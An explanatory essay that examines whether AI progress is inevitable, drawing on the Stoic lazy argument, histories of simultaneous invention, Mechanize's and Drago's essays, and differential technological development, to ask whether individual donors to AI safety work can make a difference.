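# Whether technological progress is automatic, and what individual donors and volunteers can do to make it safer

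## What does it mean to say that technology advances automatically?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that can do work that otherwise takes human thought. Companies invest very large sums in it, and several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. Some of the field's leading researchers fear the result. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who contributed to the discoveries behind the AI boom of the 2010s, signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

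Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more. Safety work is research, policy work and campaigning to prevent serious harm from them. Investors pay for capabilities work because they expect a return, while safety work depends in part on donors and volunteers. Whether an ordinary donor or volunteer can change anything depends on how technology comes about, and one common answer is that it advances automatically.

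Social scientists call the general view technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. The paper argues that determinists are right that physical and energy limits constrain what AI can become, but that they give too little weight to individuals and organised groups. Applied to a single technology, determinism is the claim that the technology will arrive whatever any person or group does.

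People who make decisions about AI hear this claim often. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently presented AI's development as unavoidable. William Dally, a senior vice-president of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded from the same belief that attempts to pause or curb AI are unfeasible. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the idea of inevitability in 2024 essays by Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, head of its rival Anthropic. The start-up Mechanize argued openly for inevitability in a 2025 essay. Both studies interpret texts, so they show that influential people talk this way but cannot show that those people are wrong. Still, Altman describes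 the path ahead as "paved with compute, energy, and human will", which implies that progress needs human will and so is not quite automatic.

### The argument in steps

Someone who concludes from all this that giving is pointless reasons roughly as follows:

1. Large investment in AI will continue.
2. If large investment continues, the technology will arrive whatever any one individual does.
3. So the technology will arrive whatever any one individual does.
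4. If the technology will arrive whatever an individual does, that individual's gift or effort makes no difference.
5. So an individual's gift or effort makes no difference.

The logic is valid, in the sense that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. The trouble lies in the word "arrive", which can cover four different things:

- whether the technology arrives at all;
- when it arrives;
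- in what order it arrives relative to other technologies, especially those that protect people from it;
- in what form it arrives.

Some aspects of a technology's development could be inevitable while others stay open. A country might be certain to get cars, for example, but could still get seat belts before or after its first motorway, and petrol engines or electric ones. The weak form of the inevitability claim is that a technology will arrive eventually, while the strong form is that its timing, design and place in the order of inventions will be the same whatever anyone does.

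Step 4 infers that a gift is worthless because AI is certain to arrive, which requires the strong form. Donors to safety work are seldom trying to determine whether AI will exist. Their gift makes a difference if it brings a safety method forward by a year or changes the design of a system that was coming anyway. How much of the strong form does heavy investment support?

The case that the technology will arrive is fairly strong, because when many rich teams pursue the same goal, the loss of any one of them matters little. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, added that people's natural competitiveness, combined with the possibilities in the technology, would bring it about. Its arrival is still not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named two conditions for a transformation of this kind: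 that present trends continue, and that superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) is technically possible. He thought both likely and neither certain. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, last updated in 2013, also allowed for hidden obstacles, a nuclear war, or a stable global dictatorship that stops the research.

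Investment also affects the date, since more money buys more researchers and computers. The date is therefore not fixed. It shifts when spending changes, and spending may have to grow just to maintain the pace. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years across a range of sectors. They also give examples of forecasters misjudging long trends. The historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, made the opposite mistake in 2005, when he expected internet use to level off at around 72% of people. In the United States it now stands near 92% and is still rising.

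Heavy investment does not determine the order in which technologies arrive, because the same sum could go entirely to capabilities work or half to safety work. Competition makes an even split less likely. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) warned of an arms race won by whoever will sacrifice the most safety for speed. So if heavy investment predicts any order, it is one in which protective technologies come late, which gives donors a reason to act. Differential technological development is the deliberate effort to speed up protective technologies, or slow dangerous ones, so that the protective ones come first.

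The same budget can produce machines of very different forms. Yudkowsky and colleagues described an "enormous design space of possible minds" and saw the task as selecting one that prefers to be friendly to people. Large budgets make it likely that somebody will build something from that space, but they don't determine what. The premise about investment therefore mainly supports the claims about whether and when technologies will be developed, while the conclusion also depends on the order in which they arrive and the form they take.

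### The lazy argument

Ancient philosophers knew almost the same argument. In 44 BC the Roman statesman Cicero, in *de Fato* (1914 translation), described what the Greeks called the *argos logos*, or lazy argument. A sick man reasons that if he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, calling one won't change that. One or the other is fated, so there is no use in calling a doctor. Cicero pointed out that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. He added that anyone who followed it would do nothing all their life.

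Chrysippus, a head of the Stoic school who himself believed in fate, replied that some outcomes come whatever a person does, but others come only together with their causes. He called the second kind "confatal" (modern writers say co-fated). Laius cannot father Oedipus without sleeping with his wife, and Milo cannot wrestle at the Olympic games without an opponent. In the same way, a patient may recover because a doctor treats him, in which case the treatment is as much a part of fate as the recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that even if prior causes determine that I recover, the sentence "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can still be true.

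Cicero's example of an outcome that will happen whatever anyone does was Socrates' death on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this "quite inapt", since the time of Socrates' death depends on what Socrates does. Only the fact that he will die at some time is beyond his control. Similarly, someone can accept that a technology is bound to arrive and still think that people's actions affect when it does.

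The sceptic Carneades objected to Chrysippus's reply. According to Cicero, he argued that if a connected chain of earlier causes produces everything, then nothing is in our power, and visiting the doctor is no more our own doing than the disease. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one later version of the lazy argument does succeed against the Stoics. These objections mostly concern whether people in such a world could be free or could sensibly deliberate. For a donor's gift to have an effect, it only needs to be one of the causes of the result.

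Fatalism is the view that the future is inevitable and that people are powerless to shape it. Applied to AI, it overlooks that investment consists of people deciding to fund a laboratory, join it or buy its products, and that if AGI arrives, it will be through such decisions. People's beliefs also affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first, which feeds the race that the believers predicted. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that people consider fewer government policies when they treat AI's path as settled. Neither paper measures how strong these effects are. If they are real, the premise that investment will continue depends partly on people accepting the inevitability claim.

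### Inevitability in early writing on AI risk

Many of the first people to worry about AI believed that technological progress was close to inevitable, but worked on safety anyway. Their central idea was the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than humans drive progress so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Vinge asserted in 1983 that it was coming. According to Fisher and Severini, he was surer of the event than of the technical process behind it, which he called "not important". This seems to imply that the people who carry out the process don't matter either.

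Ten years later he was more careful. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge asked whether such progress is avoidable and, if not, whether people can guide events so as to survive. He thought it was unavoidable, but that people could at least partly shape how it happens. As the initiators, he wrote, they have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", so that things happen in less harmful ways.

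The same split explains a passage in Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, a pre-2005 introduction for people interested in bringing about the Singularity. The FAQ calls the Singularity inevitable and gives this as the reason to concentrate on making it safe. This makes sense if only the arrival is inevitable, because people can then still influence the Singularity's form but would waste their effort trying to cause it. If its form were inevitable too, as a fatalist would believe, working on safety would be pointless.

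However, the FAQ held only loosely to inevitability. Worley wrote that if the Singularity had not occurred by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it, and he wanted it as soon as possible, so he must have thought that people could affect the date. He also assumed that research towards the Singularity would both bring it closer and make it safer. Donors to safety work have reason to examine this convenient assumption, since work that brings a danger closer may reduce safety more than it improves it.

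In a 2010 paper from the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, Yudkowsky and colleagues declined to predict whether advanced AI would go well or badly, explaining, "If the outcome were predetermined there would be no point in trying to intervene." They meant whether the consequences would be good, so this does not contradict Worley's claim about whether technology arrives. They were also doubtful about automatic progress in general. They treated AI as mainly a software problem that needed new insight and that faster hardware alone would not solve, and they did not express much confidence that human-level AI would come within a few decades. Although they thought AI's effects were not settled, they expected a global treaty restricting it to be difficult to enforce because of the benefits and competitive advantages AI offered.

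### When one share seems too small

Someone can reject fatalism and still doubt that a gift matters. They may think that AI's development depends on what people do, but that so many people and so much money are involved that one person's contribution is negligible. This position is better than the lazy argument because it is a claim about the size of a gift's effect, which we can test with evidence. It may be true of some gifts and false of others.

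Testing it means asking what would have happened without the gift, the grant or the person, which is known as the counterfactual. If the sick man's neighbour had already sent for a doctor, the man's own call changes very little, even though a doctor does cure him. Displacement is the similar case in which a donor pays for a project that another funder was about to support. The project would have gone ahead anyway, so the donor's real effect is whatever the other funder does with the money saved.

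The marginal effect is what one more dollar or hour changes, given everything that others already spend, and it can differ a good deal from the average effect. Suppose an organisation employs ten researchers on $2 million a year, or $200,000 each. Another $200,000 might achieve less than the average if it pays for an eleventh researcher to take the project that the other ten passed over, or far more if it buys computers that all ten were waiting for. Dividing past results by past spending gives only the average, so a donor cannot use it to work out which of these would happen.

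A small share can still have an effect. If the organisation hires a researcher each time it collects $100,000, a gift of $100 will usually leave the number of researchers unchanged. But if the donor doesn't know how close the fund is to its next hire, the gift has about a one in a thousand chance of completing the sum. Its expected effect (the size of the effect times its probability) is a thousandth of a researcher, which is what $100 should buy at that price. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the researcher achieves.

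A contribution's share also depends on which total it is measured against. Almost any private gift is negligible beside all the investment in AI, but safety work has been a far smaller pool. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that their institute was too small to do all the research it thought necessary, and proposed to seed research programmes whose benefits would compound over time. Three years later, MIRI listed those working on the problem as itself, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and "a few other researchers". One more competent person, who would hardly have been noticed in the computer industry, would have been a noticeable addition to that group.

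Donors call this property neglectedness, meaning that a problem gets few resources for its size. They take it as a sign that extra resources would do more, reasoning that the most useful tasks are still undone. It doesn't prove this, since a problem may attract little money because nobody yet knows how to spend it well. The field has also grown since 2013, so a list of researchers from that year can't establish how short of money safety work is now.

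## Would the same technologies arrive whoever worked on them?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, make one of the boldest recent cases for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They claim that people will end up with much the same inventions, in a similar sequence and by similar means, whatever anyone chooses now. This is close to the strong form of the inevitability claim. The main difference is that they accept that bans and regulation can delay a technology.

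### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues start their argument from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or install electric lights before learning to generate electricity. They call this structure the "tech tree", and they think people discover it rather than design it.

Barnett and colleagues argue that once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for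 nearly identical telephones. The example from AI is GPT-4, OpenAI's language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more). Barnett and colleagues estimate from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and Europe's had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax collectors and hereditary nobles. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

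Finally, competition puts those who give up a technology at a disadvantage. A country loses little if it has a good substitute, which is how Barnett and colleagues explain the limits on nuclear power. It loses more when the technology gives its rivals something irreplaceable. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to be especially hard to hold back because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work.

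They apply the same reasoning to the form AI takes. Someone with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no human workers. They conclude that companies building autonomous workers should beat companies building tools for people, so a future with only AI tools isn't a real option.

Mechanize has an interest in this conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". That is a reason to check the examples, although it doesn't make them wrong. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago argues that people who truly believed their cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it. He compares the founders to Karl Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. Drago's objection is a version of the lazy argument, and Chrysippus's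 reply also answers it, since full automation might be certain partly because people will work on it. Mechanize can therefore consistently recruit for something it considers inevitable, as long as it doesn't also believe that the date is fixed and can't be brought forward.

### Counting simultaneous inventions

A few cases of two people inventing the same thing could be coincidences, given how many inventions there have been. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a much longer list of discoveries and inventions that more than one person made independently between 1420 and 1901, based on a search of scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have been the first to apply electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once the railway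 and the electric motor existed.

The writer Kevin Kelly built on their list in *What Technology Wants* (2010), which argues that technology follows a largely predetermined path. One of his examples is sunspots, which four observers each discovered in 1611. He also drew on the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that only discoveries made once needed explaining. Merton held that even these would soon have had a second discoverer if researchers did not drop a project when somebody else got there first.

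Surveys give this some support. Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists in 1974 whether anyone had ever anticipated their research. According to Kelly, 46% believed it had happened once or twice and 16% three times or more. Jerry Gaston found similar rates among 203 high-energy physicists in Britain. These are researchers' own impressions, but they suggest that duplication is common in ordinary science as well as among famous inventors. Kelly also cites Adam Jaffe's study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions. In 70% of cases, both parties could prove they had a working model within a year of each other. This is weaker evidence, because a dispute requires two claimants.

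The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, giving 1,546 cases. He counted how many had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on up to six. Larger groups were rarer, and the proportions fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce when there are many opportunities for them. Kelly concludes that who finds what is essentially random, so that inventors are more or less interchangeable.

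The mathematics is less favourable to inevitability than this makes it sound. Let λ be the average number of people who independently make a given discovery within some period. Under a Poisson distribution, the probability that exactly *k* people make it is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1. Two people then make the discovery 18% of the time, three people 6% and four people 1.5%. A historian who looked for multiple discoveries would find plenty of them. But exactly one person makes the discovery 37% of the time, and nobody makes it in the other 37%. The same process that produces so many multiples would leave more than a third of possible discoveries unmade in that period, and these would never appear on anyone's list. Only when λ is large does a discovery become nearly certain. At a λ of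 5, the chance that everyone misses it is below 1%.

The formula also roughly estimates what one more researcher adds. Suppose the newcomer has a small probability *p* of making the discovery. They change whether anyone makes it only if everyone else fails, so they raise the overall probability by *p* × e^(−λ). This is less than 1% of *p* in a crowded field where λ is 5, and about 90% of *p* in a neglected field where λ is 0.1. The model assumes that people work independently, and it ignores the value of making a discovery sooner. Still, it shows why we can't judge how much an extra person matters in a field with few researchers from the history of the telephone, which many people were trying to invent.

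Professional inventors describe a similar difference between fields. Jay Walker, who ran a laboratory for producing patentable ideas, told Kelly that in a crowded area such as e-commerce, other people had probably already thought of every tool. For a complex system in an unusual area, he said, "there won't be many others". Nathan Myhrvold, whose company Intellectual Ventures does similar work, estimated that, as far as the company knew, other people had also come up with about 20% of its inventions. These are founders' guesses, but neither man thought every invention was equally replaceable.

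### What the lists leave out

The compilers of these lists were looking for multiple discoveries and relied on well-documented cases, so the lists are not a random sample of inventions and may overstate how common duplicates are. Kelly thinks they understate it, because most duplicates go unrecorded. Some are military or company secrets, some appear in obscure languages, and many are half-finished projects that a researcher gave up after reading someone else's paper. He is probably right that there are many unrecorded duplicates, but nobody knows how many discoveries had no one else close to making them.

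Merton's rule makes this harder to find out, because it treats every discovery made once as one that somebody else was about to make, so no case can count against it. Kelly's discussion of Albert Einstein illustrates the problem. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thought someone else would have arrived at relativity, "but not for at least ten years or more". Kelly concludes that the greatest genius can get ahead of the inevitable by "maybe 10 years", which turns Isaacson's minimum into something like a maximum. Even ten years would be a long time for anyone trying to have a safety method ready before a dangerous technology arrives.

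How often inventions were duplicated also depends on how precisely we describe them. Many people invented "the telephone", but perhaps only one invented a particular circuit for it. Bell filed a patent application, while Gray filed a caveat, a notice that he was still working on an invention. Accounts disagree about who filed first. Barnett and colleagues report that Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, but Kelly says Gray applied three hours before Bell. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, using different methods. Two astronomers predicted Neptune's position in 1846 from different orbits that happened to coincide that year.

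Kelly accepts this point and builds it into his theory. Before Edison, 23 people made incandescent light bulbs, with different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly thinks the electric incandescent bulb was inevitable, but the specific design of a tungsten coil inside an oval vacuum bulb was not. He claims inevitability only for general ideas, and expects particular designs to vary with money, culture, personality and luck.

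Even when several groups discover the same idea, only one may develop it. During the Second World War, secrecy kept teams of nuclear scientists apart. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, independently worked out the four-factor formula, which Kelly describes as essential for making a nuclear bomb. Four teams mostly ignored it as theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of them went on to build the bomb. The discovery of the formula looks inevitable, but which country had the weapon first depended on what people did with it.

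The transistor has a similar history. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier online version of Kelly's chapter, describes how two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did in the United States. France was putting its science money into nuclear power. Westinghouse saw no home market for transistors and closed the laboratory, while the United States invested heavily in semiconductors. If Bell Labs had failed, the world would probably still have got the transistor, though perhaps later and from a different industry.

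### Societies that developed apart

Inventors in the 1870s read the same journals and could buy the same parts, so their work was never completely independent. Societies separated by oceans provide a better test. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also came up with 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly used the catalogue to compare the order in which the innovations appeared in each region. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the first three regions scored 0.93, and adding the Americas lowered this to 0.85.

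This is the best evidence that the order of inventions is partly fixed. Some of the match is unsurprising, since people need thread before they can make textiles. But pottery also came before metalwork everywhere, and rock art before sewing, and Kelly knows of no simple reason why either had to. However, the catalogue contains only innovations that arose in at least three regions, so it omits any that only one region made. The shared order is also weak evidence about dates, because two societies can go through the same sequence thousands of years apart.

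The wheel illustrates both limits. Barnett and colleagues list it among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. But as Drago points out, people in Mesoamerica knew about wheels and put them on toys, yet had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They had roads, including a Maya one that ran almost straight for over sixty miles. Kelly agrees in his own online chapter that archaeologists have found no wheeled vehicles in the ancient Americas except toys, although people elsewhere had used wheels since about 3000 BC.

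Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, further south, had llamas but used them as pack animals. He shows that wheeled transport was possible, but not that it would have been worth the trouble on the local terrain. Either way, whole societies had the idea and didn't use it. Drago adds that people sometimes lose technologies. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

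Someone who believes technology is inevitable can answer that the wheel eventually reached Mexico. Drago says this makes the claim unfalsifiable, because no delay could refute it if the time allowed is unlimited. He also accuses Barnett and colleagues of narrowing their claim. They first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, but later restrict this to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Defenders of the theory can then explain any undeveloped technology by deciding afterwards that its advantages weren't large enough. Barnett and colleagues come close to doing this with human cloning, which they set aside as too slow to pay off.

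The objection is fair, but it applies more to how Barnett and colleagues state their theory than to the idea behind it. They could make the theory testable by naming a technology, the advantage it offers and a deadline. For AI they name the first two, predicting that companies will eventually automate virtually all human jobs because this will make them more competitive, but they don't give a deadline.

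### How competition changes the answer

Drago's exceptions and the examples from Mechanize can both be right, because the answer depends partly on scale. A theory called military–economic adaptationism explains how. Any one society, company or laboratory can turn down a technology or change its design. But those that adopt technologies which make them richer or stronger tend to outgrow, outsell or conquer the others, and the others often copy them to survive. So although people in a single workshop make choices, the same useful technologies spread almost everywhere over several centuries of competition between states, even though no individual had to choose them.

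On this account, the peoples of Mesoamerica could do without wheeled transport while none of their rivals had it, but their isolation ended in 1519. The mechanism requires real competition, a technology that gives a large advantage, and enough time for the winners to pull ahead. People have more freedom when any of these is missing. AI meets the first two conditions, since both companies and governments compete over it, which makes this the most serious argument that capabilities will advance whoever drops out.

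Donors can influence the form a technology takes, because choices are open at the small scale, but their effect lasts only if competition doesn't undo it. Suppose a safety method makes an AI system half as useful. Companies that adopt it will lose customers to companies that don't, unless a rule binds them all. If the method has almost no drawbacks, or makes the system more reliable for its users, it could spread like any other improvement. Competition therefore gives donors a reason to prefer methods with few drawbacks or rules that apply to every company.

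Other critics of determinism object that a few people and moments matter far more than the rest, so small differences can change the course of history. In September 1983, Soviet warning systems signalled an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed and ended much technological progress. An invention's effects also depend on its setting. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it changed much less there, partly because Chinese writing needed thousands of characters.

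These cases show that one person can matter enormously, but not that the sequence of inventions would have been different, since Petrov's decision allowed existing trends to continue. Small differences also don't always add up to larger ones over time. Kelly's regions had tens of thousands of years to develop differently, yet the innovations they shared came in much the same order. Few people can tell in advance whether they will be in Petrov's position, so his example is little help in deciding where to give.

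### Why forecasters read the same history differently

The evidence so far concerns technologies that people have already built. It suggests that when the next step is within reach, somebody usually takes it, but it doesn't reveal how many steps remain before AGI or whether the later ones are harder. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about this rest largely on beliefs about history that technical knowledge can't settle. They divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. In their view, three questions separate the camps:

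- whether intelligence without a biological basis is possible, and whether we could recognise it;
- over what length of time anyone can sensibly make technological predictions;
- whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stagnate.

The record of past progress does little to settle the dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, whose forecast of internet use was too low. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau. But he thinks a new technology takes over each time, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Modis thinks this overall growth is itself an S-curve and that we are somewhere in the middle of it. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so both theories can fit the same past data. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. The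 economist Daron Acemoglu avoids the problem by limiting his forecast of AI's effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini describe the third question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further progress. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, and accelerates if innovations do, because each innovation then makes the next easier. We can't tell from lists of simultaneous inventions which will happen, because two people can solve the same problem in the same year whether the next problem is easier or harder.

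Nick Bostrom, who rejected the arguments of Kurzweil and Vinge, relied on surveys of researchers to estimate when human-level AI would come. Fisher and Severini note that only 31% of those invited answered the more recent survey, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. Researchers who already took human-level AI seriously were probably more likely to reply. The surveys were therefore a weak independent check on the belief that it was coming, though their estimates could still be right.

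### Which kinds of inevitability the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest on whether a technology arrives. If a technology is a short step from what already exists, would give its owners a large advantage, and is being pursued by many people, stopping any one of them is unlikely to prevent it. More capable AI systems fit this description well. Whether AGI does too depends partly on how far away it is, which we can't learn from the history of invention.

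The date of arrival is less certain. In busy fields, rivals are often only months apart, so removing one inventor might barely change when an invention appears. But Isaacson estimated a gap of ten years or more for relativity, and the gap for the wheel was thousands of years. Barnett and colleagues treat GPT-4's arrival as quick because it came two years after enough computing power existed, but when that much computing power became available depended on how much companies spent on chips. Drago adds that publishing the transformer, the design behind models like GPT-4, was not Google's most profitable option.

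The tech tree only partly determines the order of inventions. If B depends on A, then A has to come first. But if B and C both depend on A and not on each other, either can come next. Drago's example is computer security. Nobody could defend the internet before it existed, but he sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. As he puts it, "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." Some AI safety methods may have to come later, because researchers can't test them until they have a system with the dangerous ability.

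The evidence is weakest for the claim that an invention's form is fixed. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that perhaps tens of thousands of people think of the same possibility at once, but fewer than one in ten imagine how to do it. Only one in ten of those work out the details, one in ten of those get a design working for long, and usually just one person gets it into general use. The figures are illustrative, but they fit the history of the light bulb. The closer an invention comes to a finished product, the fewer people are working on the same version, and the more each person's choices affect the result. Barnett and colleagues may still be right that competition will favour autonomous AI over tools, but "autonomous AI" is a general description that doesn't specify how such systems would behave or how well people could control them.

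The argument that capabilities will arrive anyway also doesn't carry over to safety work in general, because it depends on many teams pursuing the same thing, with large rewards for whoever succeeds. Some safety methods meet these conditions because customers want products that work reliably. But a method that mainly protects people who aren't customers may have only a few researchers working on it and no company that would lose money by ignoring it. The fact that more than one inventor developed the telephone is no reason to expect that someone else will soon develop such a method.

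## Can people change when a technology arrives, or what comes first?

If no company would lose money by ignoring a safety method, somebody has to bring it forward on purpose. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed doing this for dangerous technologies in general. He accepted much of the inevitability claim, because he thought that with many independent governments and limited surveillance, it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for self-replicating nanobots, because a single breach could be fatal.

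Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He called the deliberate use of this influence "differential technological development". In biotechnology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

The principle doesn't settle which technologies to speed up. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers and because people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. His Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg repeats this argument in *Differential Technology Development* but notes that AI safety researchers still dispute it. The case for waiting depends largely on how much safety research would progress in the extra time. If it progressed a lot in ten more years, AI's arrival would be safer,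 but otherwise waiting would mostly prolong our exposure to other risks.

### When changing the order lowers risk

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for governments, companies and philanthropists. They recommend advancing three kinds of technology ahead of the risks they address:

- safety technologies, which modify the dangerous technology itself, such as the code locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s;
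- defensive technologies, which reduce the harm without changing the underlying technology, such as seat belts;
- substitutes, which do the same job with less risk, such as clean energy.

The examples are Sandberg's. He adds that the military resented the code locks and may have set the codes to all zeros, which illustrates how weak a safety measure can be when engineers add it late. Sandbrink and colleagues were more hopeful about late action in their original 2022 abstract, and thought the approach could still help after a harmful technology had spread widely. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) is a peer-reviewed version under a new name.

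The approach requires people to predict which technologies will be dangerous and which will be protective. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be unusually destructive, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones.

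The protective technology also has to act fairly directly on the danger, be safe itself, and be something that extra research can speed up. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers meets these conditions well. Cryptographers know that a powerful quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, and they are replacing it before anyone has built one. AI is a harder case because it is a general-purpose technology, and Sandberg considers the effects of such technologies especially hard to predict.

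Starting work on a protective technology can take a single funder, whereas holding back a dangerous one requires nearly everyone who could release it to agree. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that it becomes a blessing when the project is good. If ten funders each have only a 20% chance of recognising a valuable safety project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Real funders take advice from each other, so their mistakes overlap and the true figure would be lower.

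### Why research follows past research

A funder can start a project, but can outside pressure change what a whole field works on? Economists study this question as directed technical change. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) built a model of an economy that can use clean or dirty technology, and asked what would make researchers switch.

In the model, total output *Y* depends on a clean input *Y*c and a dirty input *Y*d:

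*Y* = (*Y*c^((ε−1)/ε) + *Y*d^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like electricity from wind and coal. If it is below 1, they are complements, and using more of one increases the need for the other.

In each period, every scientist chooses to work on clean or dirty machines. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage, so the same success produces a better machine in the more advanced sector. Scientists also prefer the sector with the larger market, because their one-period patents earn more there. High prices draw some research to the smaller sector, but this effect is too weak when clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. If dirty technology starts ahead, it therefore attracts the scientists and gets further ahead.

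A tax on dirty production or a subsidy for clean research can break this cycle. Once clean technology is advanced enough, scientists choose it for their own profit and the government can end the subsidy. Starting later means the subsidy has to last longer. Suppose, as a simplified example, that dirty technology is twice as productive as clean, that whichever one scientists work on improves by 5% a year, and that they will switch to clean on their own once the two are equally productive. A subsidy that moves all of them to clean research has to last about 14 years. If the government waits ten years, dirty technology will be more than three times as productive, and the subsidy will have to last about 24 years.

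This result depends on ε. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the policy has to be permanent if the inputs are weak substitutes. If they are complements, the only way to avoid environmental disaster in the model is to stop economic growth. In *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, Donald (2023) adds that the size and speed of a switch also depend on how much research on each technology benefits from research on the others.

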